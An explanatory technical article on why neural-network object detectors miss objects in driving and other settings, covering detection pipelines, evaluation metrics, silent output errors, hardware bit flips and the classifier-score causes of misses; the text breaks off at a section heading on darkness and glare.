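# Missed objects as a safety hazard: silent output errors in deployed neural networks

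## What a detection network reports and what counts as a missed object

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image and giving each one's position and kind. Engineers mostly use neural networks for it. These are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights rather than hand-written rules, and a training procedure adjusts those weights using labelled images. Cars use these detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, hospitals use them to mark possible tumours on scans, and security checkpoints use them to find weapons in luggage.

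A missed object, or false negative, is an object in the scene that the system should have reported but did not report correctly. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported object that is not there. These definitions do not specify how far off a reported position can be and still count as correct, or which objects the system should report.

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) calculate how much distance an automatic emergency brake needs to stop for a pedestrian when the car is travelling at 30 km/h. They allow 0.4 seconds for processing, in which the car covers about 3.3 m, and 11.8 m for braking on a road with poor grip. They round these up to 4 m and 12 m, then add 2 m of margin and 4 m for the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car, for a total of 22 m. If the pedestrian is closer than that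 when the system first responds, the car may not stop in time.

### From camera image to brakes

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two classic families of detector process an image. The network's first layers turn the camera's grid of pixel values into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that encode visual patterns. The detector then lays a dense grid of candidate rectangles of various sizes and proportions over these maps. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN scores each candidate for whether it contains an object of any kind and keeps the highest-scoring ones, about 1,000 for a 640-by-480 image. A one-stage detector such as RetinaNet skips this selection and passes on all 163,206 candidates.

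For each remaining candidate, one component shifts and stretches the rectangle into a bounding box that fits the object tightly. Another component computes a confidence score for every kind of object on the target list and for "background". The best candidate for the pedestrian beside the van might score 0.28 for "person", because the van hides her legs. The system then discards every candidate that scores below a fixed minimum, the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it discards all the candidates for her, and later stages receive no information about her.

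Several surviving boxes often cover the same person. A routine called non-maximum suppression works down from the highest score and deletes any box that heavily overlaps a higher-scoring box with the same label. Some newer detectors skip this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a branch of the network learns to output a single box per object. Either way, the output is a list of boxes, each with a label and a score.

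The detector processes each image separately, so a tracker links its results over time. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a typical arrangement. In the Autoware Foundation's *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design*, detection runs frame by frame, tracking associates the results across frames, and a further module predicts where each object will go. If the detector's output drops out, an interpolator fills the gap by carrying objects forward from their tracks. In the interface that the Autoware Foundation documents, each entry in the resulting object list holds the object's kind, shape, position, motion and predicted paths, along with a probability that the object exists.

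A tracker can bridge only a limited number of consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops a known object after nine consecutive misses, and five further misses lead to a crash. A tracker also needs an initial detection. If the pedestrian by the van never scores above the threshold, the tracker has no track of her to carry forward.

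The last component is the planner, the software that chooses a path and a speed based on the object list. It brakes if the list contains a pedestrian ahead and otherwise keeps the car moving, which is the right decision given the list.

Because a tracker can compensate for an isolated miss, a miss rate (the share of objects present that the system misses) must specify whether it is measured per image or per encounter. A per-image rate counts a pedestrian once in every image in which she appears, while a per-encounter rate counts her once and records a miss only if the system fails to detect her in time. The per-encounter rate cannot be calculated by simply multiplying per-image rates together, because someone half hidden in one image is usually half hidden in the next, so misses tend to occur in consecutive images.

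### Overlap, precision and recall

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes that human annotators drew. The two rarely match exactly, so researchers usually measure their overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.

Suppose the annotators' box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000. The detector outputs a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. If the box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33. Most benchmarks use 0.5 as the threshold for a match, so only the first box matches.

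The criterion for matching a box to an object is a convention that varies between studies. A box around only the upper half of a pedestrian has an intersection over union (IoU) of exactly 0.5. Feifel and colleagues require more than 0.5 and would count the pedestrian as missed, while *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection, accepts 0.5 and would count the pedestrian as detected. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, match boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by overlap. Each real object can normally be matched to only one box, and any extra box on it counts as a false alarm.

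After matching, three counts remain: true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Two ratios summarise them.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported objects that are real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found. The miss rate is 1 minus recall.

Object detection has no count of correct rejections because, as Rønnestad and colleagues point out, any image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not report.

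Both ratios depend on the confidence threshold. For example, a detector might produce seven boxes for an image with four pedestrians. The boxes on three of the pedestrians score 0.95, 0.88 and 0.55, and the box on the pedestrian by the van scores 0.28. The other three boxes are on a signpost (0.62), a reflection in a shop window (0.35) and a shadow (0.12).

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
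|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold lets the network detect the pedestrian by the van, but it also produces a false detection in the shop window. A car that brakes for false detections interrupts its journey and surprises the driver behind.

Setting a detector's threshold low enough to minimise missed pedestrians can produce many false alarms, as Feifel and colleagues found with detectors of the 2022 generation. They trained 44 pedestrian detectors and tested them on 348 clearly visible pedestrians in CityPersons, a collection of city street images. All 348 stood roughly within the 22 m braking distance. For each detector, the researchers found the highest threshold that kept its misses among the 348 to a minimum. At that setting, even the best detector produced 0.48 "ghost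 detections" per image, meaning false alarms with no pedestrian nearby to explain them. With a camera that takes ten images a second, that would be about five ghost detections a second before any tracker filters them. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed someone with the threshold at 0.01. The worst miss rate was 0.29% per image, which works out at one of the 348 pedestrians. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same images on which they counted the misses, so performance on unfamiliar streets would probably be somewhat worse.

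Designers can also set a high threshold. According to the Autoware Foundation, Autoware's planned camera-only detector will have one to suppress false alarms, but it will supplement a detector that uses lidar (laser range measurements). Because the threshold matters this much, a miss rate is hard to interpret without it. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* computes its rates at four thresholds, from 0 to 0.75, while Miller and colleagues use a single threshold of 0.3.

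### Which objects count

A detector has a list of target classes, and everything else counts as background. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the only targets are "person" and "dog", so trees, fences and frisbees are background, and the detector is right to output nothing for them. Likewise, if deer are not on the list, the detector is right to output nothing for a deer in the road, and the benchmark will not record a miss even if the car hits it.

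In newer "open-vocabulary" detectors, the list of classes depends less on the training data, because they can take their targets from a text prompt or an example picture while in use. The YOLO26 family that Jocher and colleagues describe includes one, which can also run without a prompt. With a text prompt, somebody still has to think to include deer. Another remedy is to detect obstacles without naming them. Autoware runs a separate obstacle segmentation, which picks out the lidar points that come from anything the car should avoid, including construction cones, whether or not the object detector has a label for it. If one component misses an object, another may therefore still report it to the planner.

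Evaluators also choose which objects to count. The most common test on CityPersons covers only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues object that this rule can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car. The pedestrian by the van, whose legs are hidden, might well be excluded, in which case missing her would not lower a detector's score.

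### Nothing reported, wrong class, wrong place

Benchmark scoring usually requires a box with the right label and enough overlap with the object's annotated box. A detector can fail this test on a pedestrian by reporting nothing where she stands, reporting something else there, such as a cyclist, or reporting a person but placing the box too far off. Scoring can count all three failures as misses, and in the last two cases it may also count the faulty box as a false alarm, so that one mistake is counted twice.

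*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that separates such cases by comparing a detector's output with the ground truth. Miller and colleagues applied its categories to Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of all objects per image, and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. In 47.2% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 51.9% of RetinaNet's, no detection was close enough to count even as a faulty one. In another 41.6% and 39.5%, the box was in the wrong place, and some of these boxes also had the wrong label. The rest, roughly one miss in ten, had a box in the right place with the wrong label.

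Both detectors are old designs and COCO is not a driving test, so we can infer little about a current car from the totals. The split is more useful because it shows that the detector responded in some way to about half of the objects that a benchmark counts as missed.

The three errors have quite different consequences for the car. A misplaced box may still lie across the lane and trigger the brakes. But if the system estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box, a box that ends at the pedestrian's knees makes it overestimate how far away she is. A wrong label still gives the planner an obstacle, but with a poor forecast of how it will move. If the detector reports nothing, the planner has no obstacle to respond to unless another component detects the pedestrian.

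### Fault, error, failure, hazard, harm and risk

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

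In the example, the fault could lie in the network's weights, if the training images contained too few people half hidden behind vehicles. The fault stays dormant while every pedestrian is in full view. It becomes active when one steps out from behind a van, and the resulting error is her score of 0.28. The detector fails when it outputs an object list without her. That list is an external fault for the planner, where it causes a new error, a plan with no pedestrian in it, and then a new failure, a car that does not slow down. The chain can break at any link. For example, if the tracker already holds her position from earlier images, the detector's failure does not cause the car to fail.

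The fault may also lie in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, and a specification can describe that purpose incompletely. If a detector ignores deer because its list of objects to detect omits them, it meets its specification, but the car still fails. They add that people often recognise such a failure only from its consequences.

None of these three words indicates whether anyone gets hurt. For that, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the definitions in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated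 Driving Systems* (2023) explains that the safety standards for road vehicles share this definition of risk. However, one of them, ISO 26262, counts only harm to persons and ties hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

The hazard is the car's failure to slow down, rather than the missing entry in the object list. That behaviour is harmless on an empty street, but with a pedestrian in front of the car it becomes what Nolte and colleagues call a hazardous event, and harm follows if neither the car nor anyone else can avert the collision. They say the probability of harm depends on how often the hazardous behaviour occurs, how long the car operates where it could hurt someone, and how likely it is that somebody can still bring the situation under control. Two cars with the same detector and the same miss rate can therefore carry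 very different risks if one drives mainly outside a school and the other on a motorway closed to pedestrians.

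## Why a missed object raises no alarm: comparison with crashes and hardware errors

When a car's perception computer crashes, object lists stop arriving, and the planner can respond by slowing the car. If the detector misses a pedestrian, however, the list still arrives on schedule and in the correct format, so the planner keeps the car moving as it would on an empty street. Both events count as failures in dependable computing, but they differ in what the rest of the car can observe, and therefore in which protective mechanisms work against them.

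### What "silent" means

Avižienis and colleagues judge failures at the service interface, the boundary where one system delivers its output to another. In the car, the most important interface is where the perception software delivers the object list to the planner.

They classify failures partly by what is wrong with the output. A list without the pedestrian is a content failure, and a correct list that arrives half a second late is a timing failure. If content and timing are both wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic. They also classify a failure as signalled if some mechanism checks the output, finds it wrong and sends a warning, and as unsignalled otherwise. The checking mechanism can fail too, by warning about a correct output or by giving no warning about a wrong one.

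A silent output error is a wrong output that arrives on time and in valid form, with no sign that it is wrong. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, it is an unsignalled content failure. An output is not in valid form if the recipient could reject it without further information, such as a pedestrian reported at a distance of minus 4 m.

Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, whereas a system with a silent output error keeps delivering output that is wrong. They call a system fail-silent if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only silent failures. Engineers want this property because other components can detect that messages have stopped. However, a component that is still running can stop its own output only if an internal check detects a problem. A fail-silent computer whose detector misses a pedestrian keeps sending lists of detected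 objects, because no check has detected a problem.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) defines the other term, silent data corruption, as hardware producing incorrect computations without explicit failure signals. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows the Open Compute Project, an industry group, in listing it as one of four possible outcomes of a hardware fault. A fault is benign if the program's output stays the same, and corrected if a protective circuit repairs the damage. If a circuit detects the damage but cannot repair it, the outcome is a detected unrecoverable error. If the output is wrong and no circuit has reported anything, the outcome is silent data corruption.

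Silent data corruption in a detector's chip can cause a silent output error, but the network can also produce one when the chip works correctly. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a trained component typically has some error rate even when it runs as intended, so designers must assume that it will fail periodically. They classify a neuron that randomly changes its connections as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network, and a fault in the training set as specific to machine learning. Both kinds of fault show up as an incorrect output for some input.

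### The argument from identical outputs

The car's perception software computes a list of objects from the sensor input, and the planner computes a manoeuvre from that list alone. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian beside a van. If everything else in the list matches what the software would output for the same street without her, the planner receives the same list in both cases. It therefore computes the same manoeuvre, and the car drives on whether or not she is there.

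The same reasoning applies to any alarm that reads only the list. The list is the same whether the street is empty or the network missed a pedestrian, so the alarm responds the same way in both cases. Sending the list to a second planner and comparing the two plans doesn't help either, because both planners start from the same wrong list.

The planner can still allow for misses in general. Suppose that one image in 1,000 contains a pedestrian and that the detector misses 1% of these pedestrians and never raises a false alarm. Out of 10 million images, 10,000 contain a pedestrian, and the detector returns an empty list for 100 of those. It also returns an empty list for the 9,990,000 images without a pedestrian, so about one empty list in 100,000 is wrong. A cautious designer could lower the car's speed a little whenever the list is empty, but nothing in the lists identifies the 100 wrong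 ones.

One objection is that a miss should be detectable because the car usually holds more information than the object list contains. The detector computed a score of 0.28 for the pedestrian before discarding the detection. The tracker may hold her position from earlier images, and the lidar may have received reflections from her coat.

This is correct. The argument assumes that the planner receives only the list. If it receives more information, the outputs for the two streets may differ, but the difference may not be useful. Passing on the low-scoring candidates would have the same drawback as lowering the threshold, because the reflection in the shop window would come through along with the pedestrian. A track from earlier images is better evidence, because people rarely vanish between images, but it exists only if the detector has already found the pedestrian. Lidar helps only if the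 van does not block the laser too.

Whether a miss is silent therefore depends on what information a component receives. If the lidar reports an obstacle beside the van and the camera's detector reports nothing, a component that receives both outputs can detect the conflict, but one that receives only the camera's object list cannot. If neither sensor detects the pedestrian, the miss is silent for the whole car, although a passenger might still see her. Runtime monitors, which check during operation whether the network's output can be trusted, use information that the object list leaves out.

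### Five failures compared

A pedestrian can be missing from the planner's input for several reasons. The detection process may have stopped. A bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, may have made the network's numbers invalid, or left them valid but wrong, so that detections disappear. Mud may cover the camera lens. Or every part may be working properly and the network may still miss her.

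The table compares these cases. The "identical second computer" runs the same software with the same weights on the same camera image.

| Case | Sign of trouble | Does rerunning the same image cure it? | Would an identical second computer disagree? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped process | Lists stop arriving | Yes, after a restart, unless the image itself triggers the crash | Yes, with the same exception | Restart, reboot or power cycle |
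| Bit flip that produces invalid numbers | Invalid values, if the software checks for them | Yes if the flip was momentary; no if it remains in memory or the chip is defective | Yes | Recompute, reload the weights or replace the chip |
| Bit flip that deletes detections | None | Yes if the flip was momentary; no if it remains in memory or the chip is defective | Yes | Recompute, reload the weights or replace the chip |
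| Covered lens | None from the computer, though the image may look abnormal | No | No | Clean the lens |
| Healthy network that misses | None | No | No | Nothing is broken; engineers have to change the network, its threshold or the sensors |

A bit flip that deletes a pedestrian can produce exactly the same list of detected objects as a correctly running network that misses her. The planner cannot distinguish the two cases, but an engineer with a second computer can. Rerunning an image and comparing two computers both test whether the hardware carried out the calculation correctly. Neither check would flag the network's own miss if it scored her at 0.28, because that is the correct result of applying its weights to that image. Some chips add long lists of numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. A rerun might therefore move a borderline score from 0.499 to 0.501, but a change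 that small would not lift 0.28 above the detection threshold.

The two answers are the same for a covered lens as for a miss in a healthy system, because in both cases the computer works properly on the image it receives. But mud usually affects a whole region of the image for as long as it stays there, so a separate check of image quality may detect it. The same check may find nothing wrong with an image of a half-hidden pedestrian, which can be perfectly sharp.

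The repairs also differ. A defective chip affects only the car it is in, and replacing it fixes the fault. When a network misses a pedestrian without any hardware fault, the error comes from weights shared by every car with that software version, so any of those cars would miss the pedestrian given the same image.

### Watchdogs, error-correcting memory and lockstep processors

A watchdog is a timer that waits for a regular signal from a program. If the signal does not arrive by a deadline, the watchdog raises an alarm or restarts the program. It detects halts and delays but does not examine the content of the output.

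Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, recorded what such timing checks miss. They placed a small circuit board in a proton beam to imitate radiation in space, while a neural network on the board sorted pictures into ten classes. The network also stopped running seven times, and a watchdog could have caught every stop. Two stops needed only a process restart, four needed a reboot or a board reset, and one ended after a sequence that included switching off the beam and cycling the power.

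However, the board twice returned wrong answers without stopping. In the longer episode, it classified 61 pictures correctly and then answered "bird" for the next 39, though none of them showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the process stayed alive, the operating system logged no related error, and the power readings were normal. The researchers found the episode only because they compared each answer with the picture's known class, and a car on the street has no known classes to compare against. Answers survived for only 62 of the 92 blocks of pictures, so there may have been other episodes. A scheduled reload of the chip's configuration ended the "bird" answers, but the next block failed to complete, so it is unclear whether the reload fixed the problem.

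Error-correcting memory protects each stored word with extra check bits computed from its bits. The simplest check, a parity bit, records whether the number of ones is odd or even, so any single flip creates a mismatch. Error-correcting codes use several check bits, which together can also locate and restore a flipped bit. These checks verify that the memory returns what the computer wrote to it. A network can miss a pedestrian even when the memory returns exactly the weights that the engineers stored, and in that case there is no memory error to correct.

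Error-correcting memory does not catch all hardware errors. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, a study from Amazon, notes that manufacturers protect memory and network links with error correction but leave other parts of the hardware unprotected. One unprotected part is the arithmetic circuitry. According to *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), a momentary fault in a graphics chip's integer multipliers produces a number that is "well formed but wrong", which no parity or error-correcting check detects. Many deployed networks use integers to save memory and power, and ordinary integer formats have no code for an invalid number, which could otherwise warn of a fault.

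To catch arithmetic errors, two lockstep processors execute the same instructions on the same data, and a comparator checks that their results match. According to Tung and colleagues, such duplication requires twice the computation, or three times if a third copy is added to outvote a faulty one. Checksums require less. When a chip multiplies two matrices A and B, the column sums of the product must equal the row of A's column sums multiplied by B. The chip can compute both and compare them, and *Syndrome Decoding* describes the overhead of detecting errors this way as nearly zero.

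Both methods detect a chip that calculates wrongly, but when a network misses an object without any hardware fault, the two processors compute the same 0.28 and the checksums match. A comparison can reveal such a miss only if the two sides differ in something other than their hardware. Salay and colleagues therefore suggest pairing pedestrian recognisers with different models and different training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a possible recognition failure.

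### What a bit flip does to a detector

In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single bit flip changes a detector's output. They needed a different measure from the usual one, average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and pools the objects from every image. A fault that fills a few images with high-confidence false alarms can lower average precision drastically, while a fault that removes objects from a few images hardly changes it.

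Qutub and colleagues therefore count images. They run the detector on each of N images with and without an injected fault and compute two rates:

- Silent corruption rate = (images in which the number of false positives or false negatives changes and no invalid number appears) / N
- Detectable error rate = (images in which an invalid number appears) / N

The invalid numbers are infinity and NaN ("not a number"), which stands for a result with no meaningful value, such as zero divided by zero. Software can check for both.

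The silent corruption rate compares a network's output under a hardware fault with its fault-free output, whereas ordinary scoring compares the output with the ground truth. An image counts as uncorrupted if the detector misses a pedestrian both with and without the fault and nothing else in the output changes. It counts as corrupted if the fault makes the detector find a pedestrian it would otherwise miss. Because the rate measures only changes caused by hardware faults, it is zero for a network running without them, however many people that network misses.

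The researchers tested YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on 1,000 images each from COCO and two street-scene datasets, KITTI and Lyft. They injected 50,000 random single-bit flips, each lasting for one image, into either the network's weights or its "neurons", the intermediate values it computes for each image. Flips in neurons silently corrupted between 0.4% and 1.8% of images, depending on the detector and dataset, and flips in weights corrupted between 1.5% and 4.2%.

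Most flips have no effect because of the way computers store fractional numbers. The detectors used a 32-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and 23 for the digits. Flips in the digits had no relevant effect. A flip in the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷, which can dominate everything the later layers compute. The result is still a valid number, because infinity and NaN require all eight exponent bits to be 1. A single flip produces that pattern only if the other seven bits are already 1, as they are in numbers from 1 up to 2. Weights are mostly close to zero, so flips in them almost never produced infinity or NaN. Flips in YOLOv3's neurons did in about 0.9% of cases.

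The detectors failed in different ways, and YOLOv3 tended to report objects that were not there. When a neuron flip silently corrupted its output for a COCO image, YOLOv3 added 333 false positives on average. This counts as silent corruption under the researchers' definition, but a planner could easily reject a list that suddenly contains hundreds of extra objects.

Faster R-CNN is the clearest example of a bit flip causing an error that looks like a fault-free network's miss. The faulty network added almost no false positives, but in images that a neuron flip silently corrupted, it lost on average 25% of its correct detections on COCO and 33% on KITTI. The remaining detections on KITTI had an average confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.89 without the fault, so the shortened list looked normal. Average precision on KITTI changed by less than 0.1%, even though 0.7% of the images had lost a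 substantial part of their correct detections.

A momentary bit flip affects one image, and a tracker can often compensate for that. To study lasting damage, the researchers fixed individual bits at 1 while YOLOv3 processed a 126-image driving sequence. They counted an effect as persistent if it appeared in at least 10 of 15 consecutive images (half a second of video). About 1.8% of these faults in neurons and 3% of those in weights produced persistent ghost objects. Persistent misses were much rarer, but this may not hold for detectors in general, since the researchers did not repeat the test with Faster R-CNN, the model that tends to lose objects.

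Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, used a detailed simulation of a data-centre graphics chip to study permanent circuit faults. They fixed single points in the chip's logic at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small arithmetic programs on it. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption and 28,000 in a hang or a detected error, so nearly half of the faults that had any effect produced no error or hang. Only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinite or NaN, so a check for invalid numbers would have missed about 99% of them. Another 50.68% were zeros, often because a fault in the control logic had prevented the calculation. The programs did not include an object detector, but zero is an ordinary value in a neural network, and a block of scores wrongly set to zero would look like a part of the image with no objects in it.

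### How often hardware corrupts results

The percentages from these experiments apply only once a fault has occurred. The best evidence on how often faults occur comes from data centres, where companies run tens of thousands of chips at once. Meta (2025) reports about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with about one per million for the radiation-induced flips that engineers traditionally worried about. It attributes many of these faults to silicon defects, and some appear only after months of use. The company had already found hundreds of affected processors by the time of *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), which reported that the errors can be repeatable and do not all come from radiation.

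Long training runs for language models indicate how often silent data corruption occurs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to it while training Llama 3 on a cluster of 16,000 chips, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. In a later job on about 32,000 chips, numerical problems and silent data corruption together caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). The problem affects chips from more than one manufacturer: *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the failures that Meta had to resolve when it added AMD chips to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA's.

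*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its language models, describes a training system that immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. The system, which had several groups of 8,960 chips each, repeated about 0.25% of steps. Of those repeats, 6% revealed hardware corruption, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. This method works because a defective chip gives a different answer from a sound one, or from itself a moment later. It would not catch a missed pedestrian, because a detector on sound hardware would give the same wrong answer each time.

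All these figures leave out corruption that nobody found. Google's count, for instance, covers only steps that looked suspicious. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, calls measuring the rate of silent corruption a contradiction in terms. The figures also come from training clusters, whose chips and workloads differ from those in a car, so they give at best a rough idea of the rate on the road.

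Even so, hardware corruption probably accounts for only a small share of missed objects. If a bit flipped during every image, which is a very pessimistic assumption, Faster R-CNN would lose less than 0.2% of its correct detections on COCO, based on the rates that Qutub and colleagues measured. Miller and colleagues found that the same type of detector missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO without any hardware fault. A defective chip can still endanger people around the one car that contains it, so error-correcting memory and lockstep processors are worth having.

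## How a network comes to miss an object

Hardware corruption causes few missed objects, so most misses come from networks that are running as built. Miller and colleagues examined the intermediate results of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to find where such networks lose objects. The final output doesn't show this, because a pedestrian is left without a box whether the detector had no candidate box there or discarded one with a low score.

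### Five points at which a detector can lose an object

The detector can miss the pedestrian beside the van at its first step, when it selects candidate rectangles. At least one candidate has to overlap her enough, which Miller and colleagues define as an IoU of at least 0.5. Faster R-CNN misses her if no candidate overlaps her enough, or if it discards those that do because their preliminary scores rank too low. RetinaNet keeps every candidate, so it rarely misses an object this way.

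The next component adjusts the edges of each candidate and can make a good candidate worse. If it shifts a box from 10 to 20 pixels off, the IoU with the pedestrian's annotated box falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and the box no longer counts as a detection of the pedestrian.

Even when a box is well placed, the classifier may score every target class below the threshold, and the detector then discards the box as background. The classifier may instead give a high score to the wrong class, such as "bicycle".

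Non-maximum suppression can delete a correct box if a worse-placed box has a higher score. Suppose a box 10 pixels off scores 0.5 for "person" and a box 20 pixels off scores 0.7. The IoU between the two boxes is 0.6, so suppression deletes the first. The remaining box has an IoU of only 0.33 with the pedestrian, and the benchmark records a miss. Miller and colleagues attribute such misses to the classifier, because suppression works only if better-placed boxes get higher scores.

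Suppression can also delete a correct box around someone standing close behind another person. This may contribute to a current shortcoming of YOLO detectors, their weak performance on densely packed objects. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortcoming.

### Tracing a single miss

Miller and colleagues' procedure starts with an object the detector missed and works backwards through the stages. Suppose three adjusted boxes near the pedestrian have IoUs of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.31 with her annotated box, and scores of 0.28, 0.19 and 0.12 for "person".

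1. The procedure keeps the adjusted boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, which leaves two.
2. It checks whether either of them scores at least 0.3 for "person". If one did, the detector must have had a correct detection and then suppressed it. Here the best score is 0.28.
3. It checks whether either box scores at least 0.3 for any other target class, which would make the miss a confusion between classes. Suppose the highest such score is 0.06, for "bicycle".
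4. Since no target class reaches 0.3, the procedure records a confusion with the background.

If no adjusted box had passed the first check, the procedure would have gone back to the unadjusted candidates. It would have attributed the miss to the adjustment if any of them was well placed, and to the selection of candidates otherwise.

### Which mechanisms cause most misses

The table gives the share of missed COCO objects that Miller and colleagues assigned to each mechanism, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a score threshold of 0.3.

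| Where the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No well-placed candidate | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Adjustment moved the box away | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Scored as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Scored as another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Correct box suppressed | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The last three rows all concern the classifier's scores and together account for 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's. Even when the output contains a misplaced box, the cause is usually the classifier rather than the component that adjusts boxes, so an engineer who looked only at the output would probably try to repair the wrong part. Using larger layers to compute the feature maps hardly changed these proportions.

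Miller and colleagues link the confusion with background to a known imbalance in training. A COCO test image contains about seven annotated objects on average, but RetinaNet scores more than 160,000 candidates for it. Nearly all of these are background, as are nearly all the examples the classifier learns from.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* offers more recent evidence that low scores cause most misses. ALFNet, a pedestrian detector, missed 43.9% of pedestrians at a score threshold of 0.5 but only 7.2% at a threshold of 0. So for roughly five in six of the people it missed at 0.5, ALFNet had produced a matching box that the threshold removed. The proportion was similar for Cascade R-CNN, which missed 8.1% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.

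Miller and colleagues repeated their analysis on three other sets of images.

| Images | Faster R-CNN missed | RetinaNet missed |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, everyday photographs | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| ExDark, low-light photographs from the internet | 28.4% | 30.3% |
| iCubWorld, objects that a person rotates in front of a robot | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| CSIRO Data61 SubT, images from robots underground | 17.2% | 16.5% |

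The mechanisms differed between these sets. On iCubWorld, the most common cause was confusion with another class, whose share of misses was 44 to 55 percentage points higher than on COCO. Miller and colleagues infer that the training images contained too few objects at such odd angles. Underground, confusion with background caused 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. Developers who improve a detector on COCO may therefore be working on errors that matter little where it will operate. The lower miss rates underground may reflect the training data rather than an easier setting, because the researchers trained those detectors on about 28,000 images that the robot team had collected for the task.

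These figures count objects in single images, with no tracker or second sensor to make up for a miss, and most of the objects would never lie in a vehicle's path, so the figures are not accident rates. The annotations are also incomplete. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a review of standard datasets, including COCO, that found objects the original annotators had left out. Failing to detect an unannotated object does not count as a miss, and detecting it counts as a false alarm.

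### Transformer-based detectors

Many newer detectors use a transformer, a type of network that weighs every part of its input against the others. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes one of them, DETR, which has a fixed number of learned "queries" that can each specialise in predicting one object. During training, a matching procedure assigns each annotated object to a single query. DETR doesn't need a grid of candidate boxes or non-maximum suppression, a step in which a worse box can delete a good one. It can still miss an object if no query predicts it or if the prediction gets a low score.

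The confidence threshold matters just as much for this family of detectors. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports that adding a module to RT-DETR, one such detector, generally raised its confidence scores. This reduced misses at every fixed threshold, but it also increased false alarms by 124% at a threshold of 0.3.

Detectors also still confuse one class with another. *EIVE* (2026) examines objects that DETR labelled wrongly despite drawing an almost perfect box around them, with an IoU above 0.9. In the examples labelled "bed", the network had given weight to surrounding objects such as pillows. *MI-DETR* (2025) shows images in which DINO, another transformer-based detector, missed elephants that blended into the background or labelled them as cows.

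These examples are hand-picked, and *MI-DETR* uses its own to promote a rival design. They suggest that the same confusions occur in transformer-based detectors, but they don't show how often. Miller and colleagues left these architectures to future work, so their percentages may not apply. None of this research covers open-vocabulary detectors, where the wording of the prompt could also affect a score.

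### Darkness and glare

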